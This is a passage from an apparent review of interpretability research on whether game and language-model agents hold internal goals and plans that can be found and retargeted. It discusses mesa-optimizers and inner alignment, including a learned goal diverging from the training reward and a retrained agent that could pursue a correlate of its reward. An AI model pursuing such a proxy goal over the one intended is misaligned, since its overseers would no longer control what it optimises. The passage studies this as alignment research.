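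To see what the thinking steps were for, the researchers designed levels where a tempting first push blocks a corridor leading to another box and target. Without any thinking steps, the agent solved at least half of the levels with a 2-square corridor, but it needed three thinking steps to solve half of those with a 14-square corridor. This would be expected if the plan has to extend backward from the far end of the corridor before it can affect the first move.

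The team then edited the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

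| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strong for the agent's own path and for box routes in the third layer. In the first layer, random vectors changed the box's route more than half as often as the probe's vectors did, so the evidence there is weaker.

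The same method can also improve the agent's play. On another 200 levels with corridors, the agent failed every time unless it had thinking steps. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels without thinking steps by supplying a part of the plan that the network had not yet computed.

AI systems can now repeat much of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published answer. Du and Chung had divided the 2025 study into 11 findings, and the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of them. The agents were better at reading future moves from the network than at changing its behaviour, and they did not discover that it plans from both ends.

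### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues returned to the network from the 2024 study and found that they could read its plan without probes. Many of its channels each stand for one direction. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "down" channel means that the agent will push a box down from that square. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 as path channels, of which 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent and 29 combine several directions.

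The network builds the plan with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Suppose that part of a level looks like this, with open floor above row 1 and to the left of column a:

```
      a      b      c      d
1    box     .      .     wall
2     .     wall   wall   wall
3     .      .    target  wall
4    wall   wall   wall   wall
```

In simplified form, the network would plan as follows:

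1. **Start at both ends.** Kernels that respond to the image activate the "down" and "right" channels at a1, where the box is. They also activate "right" at b3, because a push to the right from there would put a box on the target.
2. **Extend the routes.** Other kernels copy each activation to the next square. From the box, "down" spreads to a2 and a3, and "right" spreads to b1 and c1. From the target, "right" spreads backward from b3 to a3. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner but makes the network favour straight lines.
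3. **Prune dead ends.** The wall at d1 produces a negative value in the "right" channel. The extension kernels spread this value back through c1 and b1 to a1, just as they spread positive values. The wall at a4 weakens "down" at a3 in the same way.
4. **Choose between directions.** At each square, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the strongest wins. "Down" wins at a1 and "right" wins at a3.
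5. **Act.** The finished plan is down from a1 and a2, then right from a3 and b3. The agent's channels copy it, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and add a path to the box. A few further channels pick out the next move.

The extension kernels shift activation by one square in the direction a push would move the box. The network has therefore learned part of a transition model, although nobody trained it to predict what its actions do. It also has separate channels for the near and more distant future, so it can plan to push one box right across a square and later push another box down across the same square.

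Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps. In one large level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Repeating this kind of edit on cases from 512 levels prevented the pruning in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. In another level with two equally good routes, they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. Four other DRC networks they trained independently had similar channels and kernels.

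They also tested how much the network relies on its stored plan. At each step, they erased a group of channels' memory of the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current image and the other channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing that of the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels.

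They also edited activations to make the agent take a different action than it was about to. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe from the 2024 study. Both scores are best cases because they count an edit as successful if any alternative direction works. Averaged over the alternatives, the probe worked in 49.3% of cases. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing the channels that pass the chosen action to the output. As with the robot that reached for the wrong object, the most reliable edit is close to the final movement and gives the least evidence about the goal.

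Knowing how the plan grows also helped the team get the network to work on larger boards. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones the activations faded before the two ends of a route could meet. The researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain and extend the plan, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on a 40 by 40 level with 1.4, so the result seems sensitive to the exact factor. The change made the network better at pursuing its existing goal.

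### Where the objective is

To give this network a new goal, an outsider would look for something like the goal line in a PDDL file. The closest match is a group of eight channels that mostly mark the target squares. The 2024 study found that one of them identifies unfilled targets and boxes not yet on a target with an F1 score of 0.928. A path channel outside the group, which combines several directions, identifies the targets themselves with a score of 0.978. Signals from channels that mark targets help stop a route when it reaches its target.

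However, information about the targets also enters the plan without passing through these channels. The image feeds into every layer at every tick, and some kernels detect targets in it and start routes at those targets. If someone erased a target from the eight channels, the network could still plan a route to it.

The memory test does not show how much the eight channels matter. They are among the 37 whose erasure had a small effect, but the network could restore them immediately from the image, in which the targets never move. In an informal note, Taufeeque and colleagues call one of the eight very important because disabling it changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

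The eight channels also mainly record where things are. They do not specify that boxes should end up on targets. That part of the objective is in the kernels that start routes at boxes and targets, extend them and join them. Bush and colleagues found that their network draws such routes even in levels with five or six boxes, and in levels with no agent, where nothing can move. They suggest that the network's implicit goal is to find feasible routes between boxes and targets. If so, the goal is built into the planning procedure.

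The preference for short routes has yet another source, the way routes grow. They extend by about one square at a time, so a short route usually connects a box to a target before a long one does, and then suppresses competing routes. The reward in Sokoban includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, which A* would add up for each route, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of it in the path channels.

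They tested this explanation in a level with a route of 7 squares and another of 13. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although six extra pushes would lower the score by 0.6 points. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network chose the short one. The test used a single level and an artificial start, but it separated a route's length from how quickly the network could complete it, which normally go together. The network favoured the route that was quicker to complete. An outsider who wanted it to ignore distance would have no separate distance penalty to set to zero.

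The step penalty influenced how the network learned to trade time against points. Taufeeque and colleagues found in their earlier study that the agent often walks in a circle at the start of a level, incurring the penalty without making progress. Making it stand still for six steps first removed about 75% of these early circles, so the agent probably uses most of them to gain time for planning. The team also trained networks with a smaller penalty for standing still, and these replaced much of their circling with standing still. However, there is no known place in the trained network where someone could change the step penalty.

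The objective might also be found in a value function. The DRC's estimate of future reward guides training, but the network does not use it to choose moves. In the 2024 study, the activations of a whole layer predicted this estimate almost perfectly, probably because they reveal how many squares the agent will step on. The study found no separate values for competing plans.

The later paper suggests that the path channels work somewhat like a value function. Positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network picks the direction with the highest value. But these values are also the plan, so overwriting them changes the agent's route without changing the kernels that determine what counts as a good route.

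The objective may have other parts that nobody has identified. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels and cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

### Changing the route or changing the target

In both networks, the successful edits to activations changed the plan rather than the goal. In the experiments with long and short routes, the researchers counted an edit as a success only if the boxes still ended up on the targets. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues steered a box along an indirect route for four steps in a nearly empty level. When they stopped, the network switched to a simpler route of its own. They report that this usually happens after they impose a poor plan. If the steering had given the network a new goal, we would not expect it to return to the old target.

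The same study came closest to changing the target. The researchers trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, then used it to try to make the agent choose another. The probe was not very accurate (F1 score of 0.543), and the edits worked in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. One possible reason is that they edited only the square in question, while the activations at other squares still indicated the original target.

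Even a reliable edit of this kind would not have given the agent a new goal. The agent has to fill all four targets to finish a level, so choosing a different target next changes only the order of its subgoals or which box goes to which target. None of these papers reports an attempt to mark an ordinary floor square as a target inside the network, or to remove the mark from a real target.

Such an experiment would test whether the planning machinery accepts any target. Researchers would have to move the mark in all the relevant channels and cancel the signals about the real target that keep coming from the image. If the agent then pushed a box to the chosen square, and still did so after a new wall blocked the first route, the target's location would be a replaceable input to the planner. Researchers could measure any loss of competence by comparing the edited agent with the unedited agent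 in a level with a real target on that square.

The objection about the cheese channels would still apply. Moving the mark may give the network a false belief about where the target is while leaving its goal of putting boxes on targets unchanged. Painting a false target into the image would probably have a similar effect without any access to the activations. A clearer change of goal would be to make the agent keep boxes off the targets, or collect them in a corner it still represents as ordinary floor. To do that, an engineer would probably have to rewrite the kernels that start routes at targets, and perhaps those that start them at boxes.

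Bush's later blog post *Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to retarget an agent in a more varied game. It says in passing, without giving a reason, that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible. The most likely reason is that every Sokoban level has the same objective, so this network, like the chess network Leela, never needed a part that could hold a different one. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could make the network pursue an unrelated goal by editing its activations, but a weaker reason to doubt that someone could make it send a box to a different square, since it already has to plan for targets in new places in every level.

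### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as proof that mesa-optimizers exist among agents that learn to act in an environment. They point to its internal planning process and its learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it ignores route length. They call this difference benign.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for search is good. The network extends several partial routes at once, drops those that run into walls and selects among the rest, and the researchers can identify the weights responsible. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. Their later work gives a reason to revise that view, because it shows two complete routes competing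 until one suppresses the other.

It is less clear that the network represents its objective explicitly. The strength of a route's activations acts as a score, and someone who counts this score as an explicit objective can reasonably call the network a mesa-optimizer. But the score depends on how recently the route connected, which directions the kernels happen to favour, and how quickly activations spread, and no part of the network specifies what the score is supposed to measure. On a stricter reading of the definition, the network searches for plans that satisfy an objective that only its weights as a whole determine.

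The evidence for a mismatch between the network's goal and its training reward is also limited. The Sokoban network preferred a longer route only after researchers wrote most of that route into its memory. Even then, it was still pushing the box to a target, unlike the imagined agent that goes to red objects instead of doors.

Wentworth's proposal needs a mesa-optimizer whose search can accept different goals. The Sokoban network is evidence that ordinary training by reward can produce a search, which some critics of the proposal thought unlikely. But this network searches for routes between boxes and targets. An engineer can give it new locations for both by changing the level, and has no obvious place to enter any other kind of goal.

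## A Craftax agent: no goal found in activations, behaviour changed through weights

After the 2025 Sokoban study, its first author, Thomas Bush, tried to retarget an agent in a game where the useful thing to do keeps changing. *Searching for Goals* and a forum version, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, describe this preliminary work. Bush found no goal in the agent's activations but could redirect it by changing a small share of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

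### A game with many goals

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and explores nine floors of a world that is different in every game. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) lists 65 achievements, such as collecting a material or defeating a creature. An agent earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points, depending on the difficulty, the first time it completes each achievement in a game. It also loses 0.1 for each point of damage and gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers. One of the designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single game.

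Bush's agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million weights. It trained for 1 billion steps and, like the Sokoban agent, is model-free. At each step it receives 8,268 numbers that describe the visible part of the map, the creatures there, and the player's inventory and health. It can also access stored past observations.

Bush expected this setting to encourage long-range reasoning that could serve different goals. The game has no single end goal, and many tasks depend on others. For example, the agent needs a crafting table to make a pickaxe, and wood to make the table. Skills such as fighting and navigating help with many tasks. A network could handle this compactly by storing its current goal in one place and using shared machinery to plan how to achieve it.

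The scoring rules stayed the same throughout training, so the agent never had to pursue a different overall goal. It only had a reason to switch between subgoals like "get wood" and "get stone". At most, then, training encouraged it to store its current subgoal in a separate part.

### Probes that did no better than the raw observation

Bush first looked for the current goal in the agent's activations. Linear probes, which can only add up activations with different weightings, learned to predict four things:

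- the next achievement the agent would complete
- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would make
- the next visible square it would interact with

The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation alone. If the agent has a wooden pickaxe and is standing next to some stone, the next item it gathers will probably be stone, and a probe can learn this from the inventory and the map. The network computes its activations from the same observation, so a probe trained on them can make the same prediction even if the network doesn't represent stone as its current goal. Probes trained on the activations would be evidence of such a representation only if they were more accurate than probes trained on the observation, and Bush found that they were not. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, probes predicted box pushes far better from the activations than from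 the board.

A study of a simpler version of the game helps explain why the observation reveals so much. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent without memory and changed one part of its observation at a time. When they swapped the inventories between scenes from early and late in a game, the late inventory lowered the agent's estimate of future reward in both scenes in 89.1% of pairs. The value function had apparently learned to use the inventory as a record of which rewards were no longer available. In 95.61% of cases in another test, the estimate was highest when the scene contained a diamond and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. An agent has less need to store a goal if its observation shows what it has done and what it can do next. But these results concern the value function, not the part of the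 network that chooses moves, and Bush's agent was a different one with a memory.

The comparison does not establish Bush's conclusion that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what is in the observation. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that two probes can score equally well by getting different cases right. Suppose the agent's next item is obvious from the observation at 90 moments out of 100, and at the other 10 the agent could reasonably go for either of two items. A probe on the observation gets the 90 obvious cases right. A probe on the activations might get all 10 unclear cases right and miss 10 of the obvious ones. Both probes score 90%, even though the activations reveal the agent's choice in the 10 cases where the observation does not.

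Hewitt and colleagues address this by training one probe on the observation and another on the observation and the activations together. If the second probe does better, the activations must add something. Using this method on a language model, they found that some grammatical information lasted much deeper into the network than the usual comparison had suggested. For the Craftax agent, it would also help to test the probes separately at moments when the agent has a real choice.

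Linear probes can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports this problem in a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for the contents of each square had error rates of at least 20%, only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear way.

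Alternatively, the probes may have targeted the wrong thing. In their earlier work, Bush and colleagues also examined an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. Their probes scored fairly poorly even though the agent showed signs of planning. They suspected that the agent did not plan a fixed number of steps ahead, so the moves the probes were trained to predict were only roughly related to its plan. The Craftax agent might likewise represent something like "prepare for a fight", which none of the four probes would capture directly.

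Bush also added the probes' vectors to the activations, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals. If a probe mostly detects "has a pickaxe and is near stone", adding its vector would at best make the network misrepresent the agent's situation. So the failure is good evidence that these vectors can't control the agent's goals, but only weak evidence that the network has no goal representation.

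### Copying weights from a retrained agent

Bush's second approach was to look for "goal weights", a set of weights that determines how attractive different actions are for different goals. The method had three steps:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as a reward only for killing cows. During this training, penalise the total size of the changes to the weights.
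2. Rank the weights by how much they changed, and copy only the most-changed ones into the original agent.
3. Measure how much of the new reward the edited agent earns, averaged over 1,000 games.

Suppose the extra training changes one weight from 0.40 to 0.90 and another from 0.40 to 0.41. If only the first is near the top of the ranking, the edited agent gets 0.90 for that weight and keeps 0.40 for the other.

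Bush repeated this with 12 rewards. Four were for killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons, four for gathering coal, iron, stone or wood, two for making torches or arrows, and two for placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the edited agent to do as well as the retrained one.

This change lasts longer than the edits to the maze networks, which the researchers had to repeat at every step. Bush also doesn't have to tell the agent where the cows are, because it finds them itself in worlds it has never seen. The edited agent stays competent, at least compared with the retrained agent. An agent trained on cows from the start, with no penalty on changing its weights, might do better than both. Bush did not report how many ordinary achievements the edited agent still completed, so it is unclear how far the new goal replaced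 the old ones rather than adding to them.

The method comes from research on language models. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, retrained a language model on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then copied about 0.01% of the retrained weights into the original model and recovered more than 95% of the retrained model's accuracy. They chose these weights by running a further optimisation to find a small set that would work. Taking the most-changed weights, as Bush did, was much less effective when they copied very few weights.

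Panigrahi and colleagues' results also suggest that the new behaviour may depend on few weights partly because of Bush's penalty. With one common training method, they found no small set of weights that worked well until they penalised the total size of the changes. Under such a penalty, training tends to leave a weight alone unless changing it increases the reward enough to outweigh the penalty.

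### One slot or many?

If the agent stored its goal in a single place, like the address field in a navigation program, all 12 rewards should mostly have changed the same weights, but to different values. Bush found notable overlap between the most-changed weights for different rewards, but the amount varied. It was high for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which require similar skills. The overlap looks more like a result of shared skills than of a single place where the goal is stored.

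The results of combining two goals are also evidence against the goal being stored in a single slot. Bush copied in the weights for two rewards at once and averaged any weights that were in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals. If the goal were stored in one slot, like an address in a single field, averaging two goals would normally produce a useless third one.

A goal can also be stored as a list of values, like the delivery robot's separate values for parcels and letters. An engineer could raise the values of cows and coal separately, and a planner would take both into account. Bush's results are compatible with such a list, but also with separate habits for hunting cows and gathering coal.

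Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern for tasks that are not usually considered goals. They trained one language model on eight tasks and located a small set of weights for each. The sets barely overlapped, although those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more. Copying in the sets for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the improvement on those tasks. One might therefore expect learned skills in general to have separate sets of weights that can be combined.

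Bush also repeated the extra training five times for each reward, with different random game worlds. Many of the most-changed weights were the same in all five runs. Five random selections of 25,000 weights would almost certainly have none in common, so Bush takes the overlap as evidence that these weights correspond to the goal.

Another explanation is that some weights in the starting network change easily whatever the new task is. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap was still well above chance when they also changed the training data and the learning algorithm. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that where the changes occur depends mainly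 on the starting model. The overlap disappeared when they rotated weights in that model without changing its behaviour.

The starting network cannot fully explain the Craftax results, because all 12 rewards started from the same agent, yet some pairs of rewards overlapped more than others. To separate the effect of the starting network from that of the reward, one would compare the overlap between two runs with the same reward to the overlap between two runs with different rewards. Bush's published percentages do not allow this directly, because the figures for a single reward count only weights shared by all five runs, while the figures for different rewards compare two runs at a time.

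### Using an old goal or learning a new one

The copied weights got their new values from 50 million steps of training on the new task, so the edited agent may be using something the retrained agent learned rather than a slot already in the original network.

The small number of weights does not settle this, because networks can learn a lot by changing very little. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained language models on mathematics and sorting tasks while changing only a random 1% of the weights. The models did about as well as when all the weights could change. Nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried worked, and the selections had almost no weights in common, so they cannot all have been a special slot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems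 from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, although each number controlled a change spread across many weights.

Large language models have already learned a great deal of mathematics, so a small Craftax agent might respond differently. Researchers could easily run the same control on it by training it to hunt cows while changing only 50,000 randomly chosen weights, then checking whether it did as well as Bush's. They could also train the agent to gather coal by changing only the weights that changed most when it was trained to hunt cows. If it learned no faster this way than with random weights, the cow weights would be unlikely to be a general goal slot.

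However, the new training probably built on the original agent's ability to find its way, fight and make tools. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that further training on artificial tasks rarely changed networks' underlying abilities and usually added a thin "wrapper" that affected when the networks used them. The cow-hunting agent may similarly have kept its old skills and learned to use them more often on cows, which would not require a separate part that holds a goal.

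Bush similarly thinks that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, and that an outsider can partly retarget it by changing their relative strength. Training it to gather coal might just strengthen the reflexes that already led it to coal. Bush found no long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a new goal, and thinks the agent probably doesn't use long-term planning to evaluate actions. The experiments did not test this directly. For example, gathering iron requires a stone pickaxe, but the original agent had already learned to make one for ordinary points, so it could have succeeded at gathering iron through either planning or a chain of reflexes.

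All 12 rewards were for things already useful to the original agent, and Bush doubts that the method would work for arbitrary goals. For a goal such as fencing cows in with stone, there might be no existing reflex to strengthen.

The method also leaves in place the inner alignment problem that Wentworth hoped to remove, because the new goal still comes from training on a reward. The retrained agent could learn to pursue something correlated with killing cows instead of killing cows itself, and copying its weights would copy the mistake. Engineers would also need to train an agent for each new goal before copying its weights.

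Bush suggests that the limit on possible goals may matter less for agents built on language models, because they may have learned about almost anything engineers would want them to pursue from their training text.

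## Language-model agents: goals given in text and goals held inside

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Programmers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a prompt describing a task and the current situation, and writes an action. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt. Bush suggested that such agents may already know about almost any goal an engineer would choose, and anyone who writes the prompt can assign one. It is less clear whether the model then holds the goal in an internal part that someone could find and replace.

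### The prompt as a goal input

The prompt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) resembles a PDDL problem. It lists four moves and shows a maze as a grid of symbols, and the instruction is to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. Someone who wants the agent to go elsewhere can move the G or rewrite the instruction. The instruction can also describe a kind of goal the designers never planned for, such as visiting every corner, although the agent may not be good at it.

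The programmers of a classical planner know which parts of it depend on the goal line. A language model converts the instruction into activations along with the rest of the prompt, and its weights add tendencies from training. The model might condense the instruction into a few activations that guide every later step, which an engineer could look for and overwrite. But its attention heads can fetch information from any earlier token, so it might instead refer back to the instruction whenever necessary. It would then follow instructions just as well without a separate internal copy of the goal.

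The prompt may also set only a subgoal. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and a model may drop a task that turns out to be harmful, as an employee may drop a task when the salary stops. Rewriting the prompt does not replace whatever makes the model accept or abandon tasks.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole maze and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just favouring certain directions.

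In some mazes, the agent had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route took it towards the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

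The researchers conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from the training text, in which keys often mean progress in a game. If so, the model has a weak aim that did not come from the prompt, similar to the Heist agents' tendency to hoard spare keys. However, the prompt for these mazes also includes an explanation of how keys work, with emphasis on needing one to open a door, so some of the attraction to keys may come from the prompt. Running the mazes without that explanation would help separate the two causes.

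To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Each probe predicted whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. In 11 by 11 mazes, a probe with a hidden layer was right for 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Across the maze sizes, the hidden-layer probe correctly labelled the goal square 83% to 99% of the time, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest mazes.

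After the model had written its reasoning, its activations revealed less about the maze and more about the next move:

| What the researchers decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | About 75% correct | About 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Longer plans were hard to read at either point. The best result, from activations before the reasoning, was getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. A decoder trained on the text of the maze would be a better baseline, as the Craftax probes showed.

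The researchers also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps and found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They infer that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence for this is mixed. Averaged over the maze sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were right in the real maze, but only 82.5% were right on the decoded map. In open areas, two of the four directions are often right, so some matches would occur by chance.

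These probes could find the location of G but not the goal of reaching it, because the instruction was the same in every run. The chess studies of Leela had the same limitation. Researchers could look for the goal by keeping the maze fixed and varying the instruction, for example by asking the model to reach the key or to stay away from G.

In preliminary edits, Arghal and colleagues also copied activations from one run into another, using pairs of 7 by 7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. When the two mazes required different moves, copying at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying at every layer did change it, but only when done at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the action. For pairs that required the same move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the edits did not simply disrupt the model.

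Neither successful edit isolates a goal. Replacing the activations for the maze at every layer is close to giving the model a different maze to read, and replacing everything just before the action probably copies a choice the model has already made. Even if a single-layer edit had worked, it would have changed the model's representation of G's location, as in the cheese-seeking network, and not its goal of reaching G. Researchers came closer to changing a goal when they steered a robot model from one named object to another.

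### Values that do not determine the action

An agent could also judge its options by a value function, and an outsider might try to change its goal by editing those values. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for such values in GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, using two tasks. In one, the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid and sees only the neighbouring squares, but its prompt records everything it has seen. In the other, WebShop, it shops for a product in a simulated online store and earns a score from 0 to 1 for how well its purchase matches a request.

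For the grid, they define the value of taking action a in situation s as

V(s, a) = −(steps from the next square to the goal)

counting along the shortest route that avoids all known obstacles. Suppose the agent is at (1,0) on the bottom row, the goal is at (3,0), and there is an obstacle at (2,0). Moving up leaves a route of three steps, so its value is −3. Moving left leaves five steps, so its value is −5. Manhattan distance ignores the obstacle and rates both moves equally.

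The shop has no map from which to calculate values. Luo and colleagues therefore had the model continue 40 times after each of several possible clicks and averaged the final scores. In both tasks, linear probes could often tell from the model's activations which of the available actions had the higher value, including in the grid when the agent had to take a detour. But the model often chose a worse action:

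| Task | Model | Probe right, action wrong | Action right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop | Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The researchers conclude that the models represent values without reliably using them. This fits the looping they observed, where an agent moves back and forth between the same squares even though its prompt contains the information it needs to move on. The smallest model looped in 81.2% of its grid runs.

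However, the researchers trained the probe to predict the same distances they used to judge the moves. The models had no such training, so it is not surprising that the probe did better. A linear probe could hardly work out detours from a bare list of obstacles, which suggests that the model has done part of the calculation. But the study compares the probes with simple rules, such as Manhattan distance, and not with probes on an untrained network. The model may therefore contain most of the information needed to compute these values without ever combining it to compare its options.

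Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations, in the amount that should have changed the values as intended, had little effect. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to retarget an agent by finding its values with a probe and overwriting them. A second method worked better. In the grid, it has four steps:

1. Take two prompts that are identical except that one marks a certain square as blocked and the other marks it as free.
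2. Record the difference Δh between the model's activations for the two prompts, and the difference Δv between the values that the probe reads from them.
3. Using many such pairs, fit a matrix B so that Δh ≈ BΔv.
4. To make the model favour an action, choose a change in values δv that would rank it higher, and add a multiple of Bδv to the activations.

For the shop, the researchers fitted B to differences between products on the same page. These edits shifted the models' preferences fairly consistently in the later layers, unlike random edits of the same size. They then used the probe to pick the better action at each decision and the edit to push the model towards it. The success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 59% to 68% for the largest. Average scores in the shop rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

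The grid test used only 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B was six maps. The researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the valid move the probe rated highest, which may account for some of the improvement.

It is also uncertain whether the edit changes how the model values its actions. The added activations come from prompts in which an obstacle appears or disappears, so they may instead change a belief, by making the model represent an obstacle in its way. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the two prompts may differ in more than the values.

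The steered agents still pursued the goal in their prompts, and pursued it better. An outsider might be able to send an agent to a different square by using a probe for the distance to that square. But the new goal would then be in the probe, which would have to determine the action at every step, and the model would not need a new goal.

### A planned rhyme

One internal edit changes what a language model writes towards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

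To see whether it did, the researchers trained a second network to re-express much of the model's computation as 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In the example they examined token by token, the edit affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

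They also inserted features for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. A line about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" now ended in "the meadow's verdant green". The model had written a different line that led to the new word, rather than just attaching the word to the old line.

The planned word is a target for that line and a subgoal in the poem as a whole. The model probably planned "rabbit" because it rhymes with "grab it" and suits a line about a carrot. When the researchers removed "rabbit", the model switched to another rhyme, so its aim of rhyming had survived the edit. Inserting "green" overrode that aim for one line, but the model would presumably plan a new rhyme at the next line break. Changing the overall objective would take a broader edit, such as one that made the model avoid rhymes throughout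 the poem, whatever the candidate words were.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their features may have missed some of the plans.

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the difference between a model's average activations for two rhymes and added 1.5 times this difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the steered models, except those worst at rhyming, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

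In a separate test without steering, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line already favored that rhyme. The team found a similar effect in answers to questions, where steering at the end of the question changed both the noun in the answer and the "a" or "an" before it.

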